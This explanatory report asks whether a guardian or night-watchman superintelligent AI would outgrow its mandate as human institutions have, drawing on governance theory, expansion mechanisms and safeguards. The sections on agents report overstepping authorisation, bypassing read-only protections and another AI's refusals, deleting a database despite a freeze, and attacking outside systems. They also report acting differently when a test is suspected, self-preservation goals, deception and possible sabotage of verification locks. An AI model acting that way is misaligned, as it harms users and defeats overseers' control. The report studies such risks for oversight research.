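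However, a real need does not settle who has the authority to meet it. The philosopher David Estlund calls the opposite assumption the "expert/boss fallacy", and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies his point to AI. A doctor may know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but that does not give the doctor the right to control the patient's diet. An institution can also easily claim that its founders would have agreed, particularly when they are dead and the claim would increase its power.

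The case for adaptive growth is strongest when an institution's founding text leaves room for it and the members later confirm it openly, as the European Community's members did for environmental law. The case is weak when good results are the only evidence of consent, because the people who lost out may judge those results differently. Communities that relied on a guardian AI for protection might not feel free to withhold confirmation if it expanded its role.

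### An agent more capable than its overseers

In decades of work on delegation, economists have rarely considered an agent much more capable than its principal. For *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson searched the field and consulted specialists, and found only two papers in which the principal was the weaker reasoner. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that someone can enforce the contract.

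The economist Robin Hanson thinks this literature is strong evidence against the fear that people will lose catastrophically by delegating to AI. Carlier and Davidson answer that it provides little evidence either way, because the models leave out the main danger, a harmful action that the principal never thought of. Their answer is convincing, since a model that excludes a danger cannot be evidence against it. They also warn that small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions.

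Rost argues that theories of government make a similar hidden assumption, that rulers and ruled think in comparable ways. He tests this by taking six requirements for any institution that holds power and applying each to a human institution, then to a superintelligent AI with a limited mandate.

| Requirement | Question | Human example | Rost's view of the AI's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess and accept its reasons? | Software that predicts reoffending | Needs new political theory |
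| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone punish it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, but open to dispute |
| Non-domination | Can people stop it from interfering at will? | European Commission | Needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower bodies cannot? | The EU's yellow card | Better design might fix it |
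| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better design might fix it |

In human institutions, one check can often make up for another. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. Rost argues that these checks would fail together if the overseers could no longer evaluate the agent, because they would be unable to follow its explanations, judge its performance or tell when to replace it. Legitimacy and non-domination would weaken for the same reason.

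Suppose three overseers each miss 30 per cent of an institution's breaches. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given breach only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if their mistakes all come from the same faulty understanding of what the institution is doing, they will all miss the same 30 per cent of breaches, and adding a fourth overseer with that understanding would not help.

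Rost is more hopeful about limits on scope than about legitimacy, because lawyers already know how to write boundaries that a court can enforce, but nobody has worked out how to justify a decision to people who cannot understand the reasons for it. This optimism about scope is plausible when a reviewer can spot a violation without following the AI's reasoning, as when the AI starts setting water prices though its mandate covers only attacks. It is less plausible when the limit depends on facts that only the AI can assess, such as whether a laboratory was close to making a weapon. Rost also concedes that the limits would have to hold against an agent able to show that crossing them would do good, which again raises the question of whether anyone could correct such an agent.

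Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep the usual checks working, so it is almost true by definition that the checks fail under a radical gap. This weakens the argument because it leaves open whether people overseeing a guardian AI would face such a gap. They might not, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A chess player who would never have found a winning move can often see why it wins once someone plays it.

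Rost considers a related objection, that a test built from democratic theory was bound to reject an AI ruler. He replies that the same test gives mixed results for human institutions. Central banks, for example, largely meet its accountability requirement. This shows that the test can distinguish between institutions, but not how large the gap in ability can get before the checks fail. He also accepts that if the AI's reasoning is hard to follow only because people lack the right tools, the problem of legitimacy becomes a technical one. His standard is also demanding, because a proposal fails if it misses any one of the six requirements, and existing institutions do not fully meet all six.

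Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to carry out its mandate. This strengthens his case against a well-behaved guardian, but he does not analyse one that deceives its makers. He considers only a single AI, though he grants that several systems with different goals might check each other. They would help less if they had similar training and made the same mistakes.

Human organisations tend to divide power as they grow. Jetschke and Standaert, in *When international organisations grow, power spreads*, studied 236 treaties of 98 regional organisations between 1945 and 2016. As these organisations gained powers, their treaties divided those powers among more bodies. The main reason seems to have been that complicated work needs specialists. The study covers only formal powers, and a dominant member or a forceful president could still control a divided organisation. An AI that could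 do all the work itself would not need specialists, so its makers would have to impose any division of power.

### Could an AI be more faithful than an official?

The opposite objection is that human history makes a guardian AI look more dangerous than it is. Liu traces the spread of work in international organisations to officials who want secure jobs, promotion and a part in important projects. An AI need not want any of these, and its makers might be able to choose its motives, which an institution's founders cannot do for its officials. An official who promises to respect a mandate may later find it convenient to break the promise, whereas an AI could have respect for the mandate as its goal. One reply to Carlier and Davidson argues that if the "contract" is the AI's own motivation, the AI has reason to keep it even when no court can enforce it.

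An AI might also stay faithful to its mandate for longer than a human institution. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a hypothetical AI that understands a constitution, aims to enforce it and has the power to do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list ageing and death among the past causes of institutional instability. A guardian AI might apply one reading of its constitution for centuries, whereas judges retire and their successors read the same words differently.

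To support this view, developers would need evidence that an AI keeps to its mandate even when it has a reason to exceed it. They could give it thousands of invented disputes, including some in which a wider reading of the mandate would save lives, and compare its rulings with those of people who have no stake in the result. They could then repeat each dispute with one change, so that the wider reading also gave the AI more power. A faithful system would rule the same way both times. It would also have to behave the same way when it thought nobody was watching, and after retraining. Years of good conduct in a job with real but limited power would be stronger evidence than any test. Researchers would also need ways to examine the system's goals directly, because one whose goal was to get the job could behave well until it got it.

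Some existing evidence points the other way. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites findings that AI agents can acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and are willing to deceive people.

An AI could outgrow its mandate even without ambition, just as judges read climate duties into the European Convention on Human Rights without gaining larger budgets. Self-interest can also restrain an institution, as J. Edgar Hoover's fear of scandal restrained the FBI. An AI that cared only about peace would have no reputation or career to protect by staying out of a dispute, so makers who wanted restraint would have to build it in separately. A system that never changed would also keep its mistakes, whereas new judges can correct those of their predecessors.

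### Which conclusions carry over?

A few well-documented cases of human institutions outgrowing short, clear mandates are enough to reject the idea that such a mandate will stay narrow on its own. But they provide no basis for estimating how likely a guardian AI is to exceed its mandate.

Findings about the principals and the text carry over best, because they do not depend on the agent. Communities would still disagree about whether to reverse a wide reading, and some would still send false reports about their rivals. Words such as "attack" would still need interpreting. Findings about ambitious officials carry over only if tests show similar motives in the AI.

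Failures of safeguards in human institutions carry over to an AI more readily than successes do. A safeguard that failed because overseers could not understand or overrule the institution would probably also fail against a more capable AI. One that failed because officials were overworked, as Interpol's screening staff were, might work better with an AI in their place. A safeguard that succeeded is encouraging only if it would still work when the institution knows far more than the people checking it.

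## Which mechanisms of expansion would act on an AI enforcer?

The human cases show nine mechanisms that can expand a mandate. Each works only under certain conditions, so its effect on a guardian AI depends on whether the AI or its principals would supply those conditions.

| Mechanism | Human example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Functional power | The EU's power over the internal market | A mandate defined by an aim that many subjects affect |
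| Implied powers | Federal wage rules that helped enforce a ban on shipping goods | A task that the listed powers cannot complete |
| Aggregation | Roscoe Filburn's wheat | Many similar acts whose small effects add up |
| Precedent ratchet | Climate duties under a right to private and family life | Rulings that guide later ones, and few reversals |
| Emergencies | The Security Council's terrorism orders of 2001 | A sudden danger, and powers that outlast it |
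| Requests from principals | European environmental law before 1987 | Principals with a problem, and an agent able to help |
| Gridlock | Clean-air policy that Congress could not undo | Correctors who must agree but do not |
| Self-interest | Officials who seek budgets or autonomy | An agent that gains from a larger role |
| Capture | Red Notices against exiled critics | Members who can steer the institution, often through what they tell it |

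### What speed, scale and copying would change

A guardian AI told to keep the peace would hold a functional power from its first day. Almost anything can contribute to a war, including a failed harvest or a rigged election. Human judges can dismiss a long chain of causes as speculation because nobody can prove it. An AI that forecast wars accurately might be able to prove such a chain, and then more of ordinary life would count as a demonstrated threat to peace.

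Implied powers matter more to an enforcer than to a court, because an enforcer needs information, equipment and places to keep them. Running a thousand copies of the AI in different countries would add to those needs, because the copies would require data centres and electricity. The AI could then claim an implied power to protect every site.

A shortage of officers limits what human governments can do with aggregation. A government that wins the legal right to police every kitchen garden can use that power only occasionally. A guardian AI could assign a copy of itself to each garden and use the power fully.

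The precedent ratchet is easier to avoid. The makers could have the AI decide every case from the original text, without seeing its earlier rulings. They might hesitate, because communities want to know in advance what the AI will do, and following precedent is the usual way to make decisions predictable. Copying also removes a warning sign, because identical copies would tend to make the same mistake, with no disagreement to draw attention to it. When two American appeals courts disagreed about home distilling in 2026, their disagreement showed that the law was unsettled.

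An AI's speed could help or hurt in an emergency. An AI that understands a threat within seconds has less reason to take sweeping powers as a precaution, and it could give up any it took as soon as the danger passed. But in an attack that unfolds in minutes, the AI would have to judge alone how far its powers extend.

Principals would have a strong reason to ask the most capable system in the world for help with other problems. A government might want it to find a kidnapped child or break up a drug cartel. A human agency can decline because it has no staff to spare, but an AI that can copy itself could not give that reason. Under the night watchman's consensus rule, one government's request would not give the AI new authority, however good the cause.

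Gridlock doesn't depend on the AI, because the consensus rule causes it. Human officials have to guess how far they can drift before their overseers unite to correct them, but an AI that could predict each power's reaction would know. It could also make hundreds of changes between two meetings of the powers.

Self-interest is the least certain of the nine mechanisms, since it depends on the motives the makers give the AI. But the night watchman's duty to protect itself could have much the same effect as ambition.

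An AI seems best placed to resist capture, since it could check each community's reports against its own evidence. However, a lie that fools one copy of the AI would probably fool the others, and governments could use their own AI systems to search for such lies.

### From "keep the peace" to seven more duties

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* shows how quickly a single aim can produce others. It starts with preventing invasions and catastrophes such as genocide or the release of a deadly virus, and then adds seven duties. In the table, a duty follows strictly if the watchman could not keep the peace without it.

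| Added duty | Reason for it | Mechanism | Does it follow strictly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | The watchman cannot stop an attack it does not see coming | Implied powers, then aggregation | Yes, but its extent is open |
| Preventing rival AIs | A rival could overpower the watchman | Implied powers | Yes, for AIs that could defeat it and might attack |
| Self-protection | A disabled watchman protects nobody | Implied powers | Yes, against attackers |
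| Self-improvement | Countries will want stronger AI than a fixed watchman could safely allow | Requests from principals | Only to stay ahead of secret rivals |
| Blocking early claims to space | Today's powers cannot speak for future people | Functional power | No |
| Preventing other kinds of lock-in | AI could make a dictatorship permanent | Functional power | No |
| Stopping underhanded negotiation | Countries will keep bargaining in an unstable world | Functional power | Only for threats of force |

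The author wants surveillance to be minimally intrusive, and expects this to be easy when guarding against invasions and a little harder with bioterrorism. But how intrusive a search must be depends on the threat. An army is hard to hide, while a virus can be made in a single room, so aggregation could extend the search to every laboratory.

The watchman could deal with rival AIs by blocking their training or by auditing them to check that they will not do anything it would want to prevent. The audit standard would therefore depend on the rest of the watchman's mandate. If the watchman later took a wider view of what counts as an attack, it could also demand more of every other advanced AI.

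The case for self-improvement takes more steps. To keep the peace, the watchman must prevent rivals, which means capping everyone's AI. Countries may resent that cap, so the watchman should improve itself until it can safely allow stronger systems. That takes resources, and the author thinks it might be reasonable to let the watchman earn them in the world economy. Each step is sensible, yet an enforcer created to stop wars ends up in business, possibly competing with the communities it polices. The argument is weakest where it relies on the countries' resentment. A fixed cap could also keep the peace, so most of the duty to self-improve is a concession to win the major powers' support.

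Space claims have even less to do with peace. The author imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave other powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. The author argues that nobody today should honour it, because the signatories did not speak for later generations or understand what they were trading. By the same reasoning, if Singapore bought a share of the universe and sent probes to settle it, the watchman should stop them. This argument is about fairness. Someone could add that unfair claims might one day cause a war, but that reasoning would also cover unfair wages.

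One commenter thinks this duty is unnecessary because later governments would ignore such a deal, much as other countries mostly ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands between Spain and Portugal. The comparison is reassuring only if later governments can still undo the claim, and self-sufficient settlements in other star systems might be very hard to remove.

The ban on underhanded negotiation would cover pressure that involves no violence. In the author's example, the United States threatens to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign an agreement. The commenter replies that most bargaining tactics are underhanded in some sense, since they use leverage over the other side. The watchman would need a theory of fair bargaining to enforce the ban, which a mandate to "keep the peace" does not provide. It would also have to judge how communities govern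 themselves to prevent permanent dictatorship.

If the major powers agreed to these duties at the start, they would not be jurisdiction creep. But if the powers left out space claims, the watchman could later extend its authority to them by the same reasoning and with the same good intentions. The duties that strictly follow from the task of keeping the peace concern the means of doing so, while the others add new ends, such as fairness to future generations.

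### How fast a ratchet turns

Suppose the watchman may inspect laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and 1,000 laboratories fit the definition. Each ruling on a borderline case stretches the definition to cover 5 per cent more laboratories, and nobody reverses any of these rulings. After n rulings the number of laboratories is

1,000 × 1.05^n

After 14 rulings it is 1,980, nearly double. A court that made two such rulings a year would get there in seven years, while a system that made 14 a day would get there in one day.

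These numbers are invented, and growth at this rate could not last because the AI would soon run out of laboratories to add. At 14 rulings a day, the formula passes a million laboratories during the eleventh day. The calculation is more useful for comparing the AI's speed with the court's. To expand no faster than the court, the AI would have to keep each stretch to about 0.002 per cent, some 2,600 times smaller than the one assumed here. A reviewer reading one ruling at a time would have little chance of noticing such a small change.

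Periodic resets, in which reviewers cancel all the accumulated rulings and return to the original text, would help if they came often enough. Resetting the court every ten years would keep it from ever covering more than about 2,650 laboratories. A weekly reset would not hold the AI to the same limit, because 98 rulings would expand its coverage to about 119,000 laboratories. It would need a reset after every 20 rulings, or roughly every 34 hours. Reviewers should therefore schedule resets by the number of rulings, not by the calendar.

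Partial corrections do much less. If reviewers reversed half of each day's rulings, the number of laboratories would still nearly double every two days.

The ratchet also depends on more rulings widening the definition than narrowing it. If seven of each day's 14 rulings widened the definition and the other seven each undid a step of the same size, the total would stay at 1,000. With eight widening and six narrowing, it would nearly double in a week. Even a slight preference for broad readings could therefore have a large effect in a fast system.

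### How AI models read written rules

Some AI models do have such a preference. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five openly available models on 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Each model judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule, once without guidance, once when told to read the rule narrowly, and once when told to read it broadly. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, the unguided verdict showed which way the model leaned.

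All five models leaned towards broad readings on average. Most of them read a few rules narrowly, including one against offending non-Western cultures. But broad readings completely dominated for the rule "minimize existential risks for humanity", the one closest to a night watchman's job.

The models also disagreed with each other. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the five most disputed rules, He and colleagues found that telling the models how to interpret a rule generally reduced disagreement. This would make an enforcer more predictable but not necessarily more restrained, because the models could all agree on a broad reading of a rule.

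In a separate demonstration, GPT-4 played a robot lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had mentioned a strict lockdown during a deadly epidemic. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 kept the doors shut to protect them. It later released them, reasoning that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good. This is only an anecdote about an old model, but it shows how an AI can treat a duty to protect people as authority to detain them.

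The conditions in the main study also differ from those a guardian AI would face. The models were fairly small and are now more than a year out of date. More importantly, the rules limited what a chatbot may say. Interpreting a ban on harmful answers broadly makes a chatbot more cautious, while interpreting a power to prevent attacks broadly would let an enforcer do more. A model that interprets prohibitions broadly might not do the same with powers.

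### Agents that go beyond the task

AI agents act through tools such as email, web browsers and file systems, so they provide evidence about conduct as well as judgment. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised, and develops them into 286 test tasks. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and suggests consulting a forum. The agent finds the answer, but also posts some of the user's private code on the forum from the user's account.

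Four models attempted every task under several settings and exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. Each task gave the agent a known opportunity to overstep, so this is not the rate in everyday use. More reasoning barely lowered the rate, from 19.3 per cent at low effort to 19.1 per cent at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). For a guardian AI, this suggests that well-meant requests could be at least as dangerous as attempts to deceive it.

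Explicit limits make a large difference. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on harmless jobs such as tidying a folder. The agent never overstepped when its instructions stated what the user had authorised, but when only that passage was removed, it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs, for instance by deleting the only copy of some passwords.

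Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one partway through and had another AI play the user from there. In one scenario, the agent needed to change a file that the system had marked read-only. All three models tested bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. After the researchers added a written rule against it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. Averaged over all the scenarios, overreach was mild, at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

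A written prohibition can fail badly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts how a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a live company database despite an explicit freeze on changes. A guardian AI would also face cases that no written prohibition covers.

It is therefore especially important how agents act in situations their rules don't cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, attributes misbehaviour in programming partly to reading instructions "too permissively". The agent assumes it may do anything the user has not clearly forbidden. This is the reverse of conferral, the European Union's rule that an institution may do only what its members have empowered it to do.

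Agents that consult the user overstep less. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the rate of overstepping was 14.0 per cent when the agent asked something before finishing and 21.6 per cent when it did not. Qu and colleagues found rates of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent for OpenHands, a system that asks before continuing, and 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for three more permissive products. Users seem to have little reason to complain about too many questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected failures reported by users, of which 7.5 per cent involved agents expanding a task without permission and 1.2 per cent involved agents asking for permission needlessly. But people may be more likely to report damage than annoyance.

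### Does trained restraint carry over to new situations?

Newer models do not always show more restraint. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 had. GPT-6 Astra then did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the version OpenAI compared it with, including in situations that its training had not covered:

- When a second AI had blocked a command as unsafe, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.
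- When Sol met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it looked for another way through in 64 per cent of runs. For Astra the figure was 19 per cent.
- In very hard hacking exercises, an agent could cheat by breaking into a neighbouring system that held the answer. Sol made a serious attempt in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra made none.

OpenAI built the tests of blocked commands and access barriers after it had finished training Astra. Astra's training had penalised cheating in other tasks but had not included traps designed to match the one in the hacking exercises. Together the results are good evidence that restraint can carry over to new situations, though 19 per cent is still a high rate of ignoring barriers.

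OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour to fix failing software tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission and switched off the requirement to approve its actions. This is a small example of implied powers, since the helper needed some access but much less than it got.

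The UK's AI Security Institute found a sharper contrast between stated and unstated limits in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

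Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6 per cent of the staff tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. The safety organisation Apollo Research found much more suspicion in its own tests, and concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour there was not substantial evidence either way.

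Anthropic also reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. That weakness would matter in a guardian AI, because a government could falsely say that the other powers had agreed to its request. Mythos 5.1 also worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related lapses occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored.

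Present agents seem to overreach more in their means than in their ends. After Claude models took harmful actions on the real internet, Anthropic concluded that the models had been trying throughout to solve the exercises they were set. This suggests that implied powers are a more immediate concern than a self-chosen mission. But the distinction is not always clear. When users only asked questions about their code, the models tested by Lim and Neo edited files anyway in 6 to 31 sessions out of 100, turning a request for information into a new task.

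### How far this is from a guardian AI

These agents mostly do short tasks for one user. They do not answer to principals who disagree with each other, and they have no authority to use force. A programming agent can also stop once the software works, while an enforcer has to keep the peace indefinitely.

A guardian AI's makers would presumably train it much more carefully than a programming assistant, and with better methods than today's. But even a low error rate would matter if the AI made many decisions. Astra's serious flags came to about 0.06 per cent of tasks. A guardian AI that erred at that rate and made a million decisions a day would make about 600 serious errors daily.

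None of these studies measures a precedent ratchet, because the models do not build on a series of their own rulings. Researchers could test for one by giving a model a single rule and several hundred borderline cases in sequence, once with its earlier rulings visible and once without. If the model interpreted the rule more broadly over time only when it could see those rulings, its developers could slow the expansion by hiding them, but hiding them would not be enough if the
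 expansion occurred in both conditions.

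## Which safeguards held, and would they hold for an AI?

Each institution described so far had some safeguard against jurisdiction creep. For each kind of safeguard, the table gives a case where it worked, a case where it failed, and an example of enforcement that can be lost because of it.

| Safeguard | Where it worked | Where it failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject exclusions | "Pay" removed two provisions from the EU's minimum wage law | The EU restricted tobacco advertising as a market measure, despite the health exclusion | A danger in an excluded subject goes unanswered |
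| General principles | Possibly the EU's 2012 strike proposal, which the Commission dropped | The EU's court has never annulled a harmonisation law over subsidiarity | Little, because they seldom stop anything |
| Outside courts | Judges annulled the EU's freeze on Yassin Kadi's assets | The European Central Bank kept buying bonds after the German ruling | A US plan to cut greenhouse gases fell in 2022 |
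| Vetoes | Russia kept climate change off the Security Council's formal agenda | A veto also protects the terrorism orders of 2001 from repeal | No resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz |
| Complaints | Igor Pestrikov got Russia's alert removed | Idris Hasan spent 43 months in jail despite a cancelled notice | Staff time spent on unfounded complaints |
| Routine inspection | Bad notices from one supervised Interpol bureau fell to zero | Interpol still approved about 90 per cent of Russia's requests | Delay to genuine requests |
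| Consent to each extension | Nuclear inspectors asked each state to accept wider checks | The Security Council bound states to treaty duties they had not accepted | Iran stayed out of the wider checks |
| Separating fact-finding from punishment | The test-ban organisation refused to guess the cause of two tremors | The United States spied through UNSCOM | The accusation against China remains unresolved |
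| Sunset clauses | The UN mission in Colombia lost two tasks at renewal | Presidents have renewed one US emergency since 1979 | Peacekeepers left Macedonia just before a war next door |
| Budget control | Members froze the test-ban organisation's budget | Opponents could not block money for the chemical weapons investigators | Less upkeep for monitoring stations |
| Exit | Britain left the European Union | The Union took on a large new task within six months | North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb |

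Nobody has counted how often each safeguard in the table succeeds, so there is no basis for ranking them. But in many of the successes, a single party could block an extension by voting no or declining to sign. Several of the failures involved existing powers, which people could have removed only by agreement. A sunset clause reverses that burden by requiring supporters of a power to find the votes to keep it.

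### What renewal votes change

The UN Security Council gives most of its peace operations a mandate of a year or less. In 1999 it set up an administration in Kosovo for twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Kosovo declared independence in 2008 and largely governs itself, but the mission stayed, because Russia could veto any decision to close it.

Missions with expiry dates can last just as long. The Council sent peacekeepers to Cyprus for three months in 1964, and they were still there sixty years later. Renewal votes have changed missions more often than they have ended them, and some changes added powers. When the Council renewed its force in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2013, it added a brigade with orders to attack armed groups. The Council authorised this growth, but the renewal gave the brigade's supporters a convenient occasion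 to propose it.

A dispute unrelated to the mission can also decide a renewal vote. In February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a small force that had been watching Macedonia's borders during the Yugoslav wars. China said Macedonia was stable, but the country had just recognised Taiwan. A month later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and hundreds of thousands of refugees crossed into Macedonia.

An expiry date on the wrong body can weaken oversight. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions had no end date, so they remained in force without the panel.

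It also matters who votes on renewal, because an expiry date does little to limit a power that its holder can renew. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and the president can do so alone. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

### A surveillance power that lapsed but continued

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies also obtain messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. Congress passed the law in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

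The first renewal changed almost nothing. The second required a court order for a narrow class of FBI searches. In 2024 Congress banned searches aimed only at finding evidence of ordinary crime and made the next renewal due in two years instead of five or six. But it also widened the range of businesses that must cooperate, and a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212-212 tie.

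By the government's own count, FBI searches for Americans' data fell from about 119,000 in 2022 to about 5,500 in 2024. The bureau had tightened its rules after a court criticised widespread misuse, so the renewal deadline does not explain the whole drop. Still, officials had a strong reason to show improvement while they were asking Congress to renew the power.

The FISA 702 surveillance authority lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on another extension. In April, Congress had extended the deadline by only ten days, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), written for a digital rights group, and it later postponed the deadline to June. Another extension then failed in the Senate when seven Republicans joined Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). In the House, a short extension needed two-thirds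 of the votes and lost by 198 to 218. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes one of the nineteen Republicans who opposed it as demanding a warrant rule. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) instead blames President Trump for tying renewal to an unrelated voting bill.

Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a court certifies the programme's scope each year, and that the law lets collection run until the current certificate expires. The court had issued a one-year certificate in March, so the agencies could continue for about nine months after the lapse. In November the government was still asking Congress to restore the law.

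This grace period made the lapse safer but weakened the reformers' bargaining position. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (NPR, *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). If collection had actually stopped in June, Congress would have been under much more pressure to renew the power on the agencies' terms.

### Leaving the European Union

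The Lisbon Treaty gave every member of the European Union a right to leave. A departing state gives notice, and its membership ends two years later unless everyone agrees to extend the talks or the parties settle on another date. Britain voted to leave in June 2016, gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020. It kept following most EU rules until the end of that year.

Leaving the EU freed Britain from most future EU laws, though Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods. Germany and Denmark could not get that freedom from the Court of Justice after they were outvoted. Leaving was also expensive. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, assumes it will eventually make the country about 4 per cent less productive than if it had stayed.

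Britain's departure did not limit the European Union's powers. In July 2020 the remaining members agreed to jointly borrow up to €750 billion for recovery from the pandemic, which a British government would probably have resisted.

The threat of exit had briefly achieved more. In February 2016 the other governments promised Britain a "red card", under which national parliaments holding more than 55 per cent of the votes could stop a proposal in the Council unless legislators met their objections. The red card would have been much stronger than the yellow card, but the offer lapsed when Britain voted to leave. Exit therefore seems to restrain an institution most when a valuable member might leave but has not yet decided to.

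### Who would hold each check on an AI?

A safeguard for a guardian AI needs a holder who can understand what the AI has done and whom the AI cannot easily mislead.

| Safeguard | Possible holder | Could the holder understand the issue? | How the AI might influence the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject exclusions | A review panel | Often, since setting water prices is easy to recognise | By classifying a water dispute as an attack |
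| General principles | A review panel | Rarely | By forecasting that communities would fail alone |
| Outside court | Judges with their own investigators | Better for damage done than for attacks prevented | By supplying most of the evidence |
| Veto | The major powers | Yes, if the request is plain | By persuading the power most likely to object |
| Complaints | Communities | Yes, for harm they can see | By acting where nobody notices |
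| Routine inspection | A technical inspectorate | Partly | By behaving well when it suspects a test |
| Consent to each extension | Every community | Yes, if the request is plain | By making refusal look dangerous |
| Separate fact-finding | Other AIs, or people with their own sensors | Depends on independent evidence | By sharing the other AIs' training and mistakes |
| Sunset clause | The major powers | Only if they can judge its past work | By shaping what they believe about future threats |
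| Budget control | Owners of the chips and power supply | Yes, for the amount of hardware | By finding other computers |
| Exit | Each community | Yes | By treating departure as preparation for war |

Hardware controls look easiest to understand, since inspectors can count chips without following the AI's reasoning. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start tracking chips immediately with site visits and security cameras. It would be harder to confirm that the AI running is the one the powers approved. Secure areas on chips could compare its code and weights with an approved copy, but existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-funded state.

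Hardware could combine budget control with a sunset clause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions chips that would run only while several parties kept approving their licences, as a possible way to discourage countries from leaving a treaty. Such chips could also enforce a sunset clause on a guardian AI without its cooperation, because its computers would stop on the expiry date unless enough powers renewed the licence.

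But the lock might not hold. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems more capable than any existing team of human hackers could defeat protections designed today, including some kinds of cryptography. A misaligned AI assigned to guard the verification system might sabotage it. Developers would therefore need to build and test the lock before the guardian had much power, and not put the guardian in charge of it.

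Deciding whether to renew would be difficult even with a perfect lock. After ten years without a war, the powers would have to judge whether the guardian had prevented one or nobody had planned one. Intelligence agencies face a similar question when they defend a surveillance power, and they supply much of the evidence themselves. If the AI were also the world's best forecaster, its warning about what would happen without it might decide the vote. The powers could reduce that influence by keeping their own intelligence services and consulting them before the AI.

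### Who may change an AI's code of conduct?

Developers already write mandates of a sort for their models. In September, Microsoft AI published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. The code also bars models from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

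Training a guardian AI to treat every breach of its limits as a failure is a useful safeguard against claims of implied powers. The AI could not justify searching a forbidden site by pointing to the attack it hoped to prevent. But the rule works only if the AI recognises the breach, and a model that interprets its powers broadly may not.

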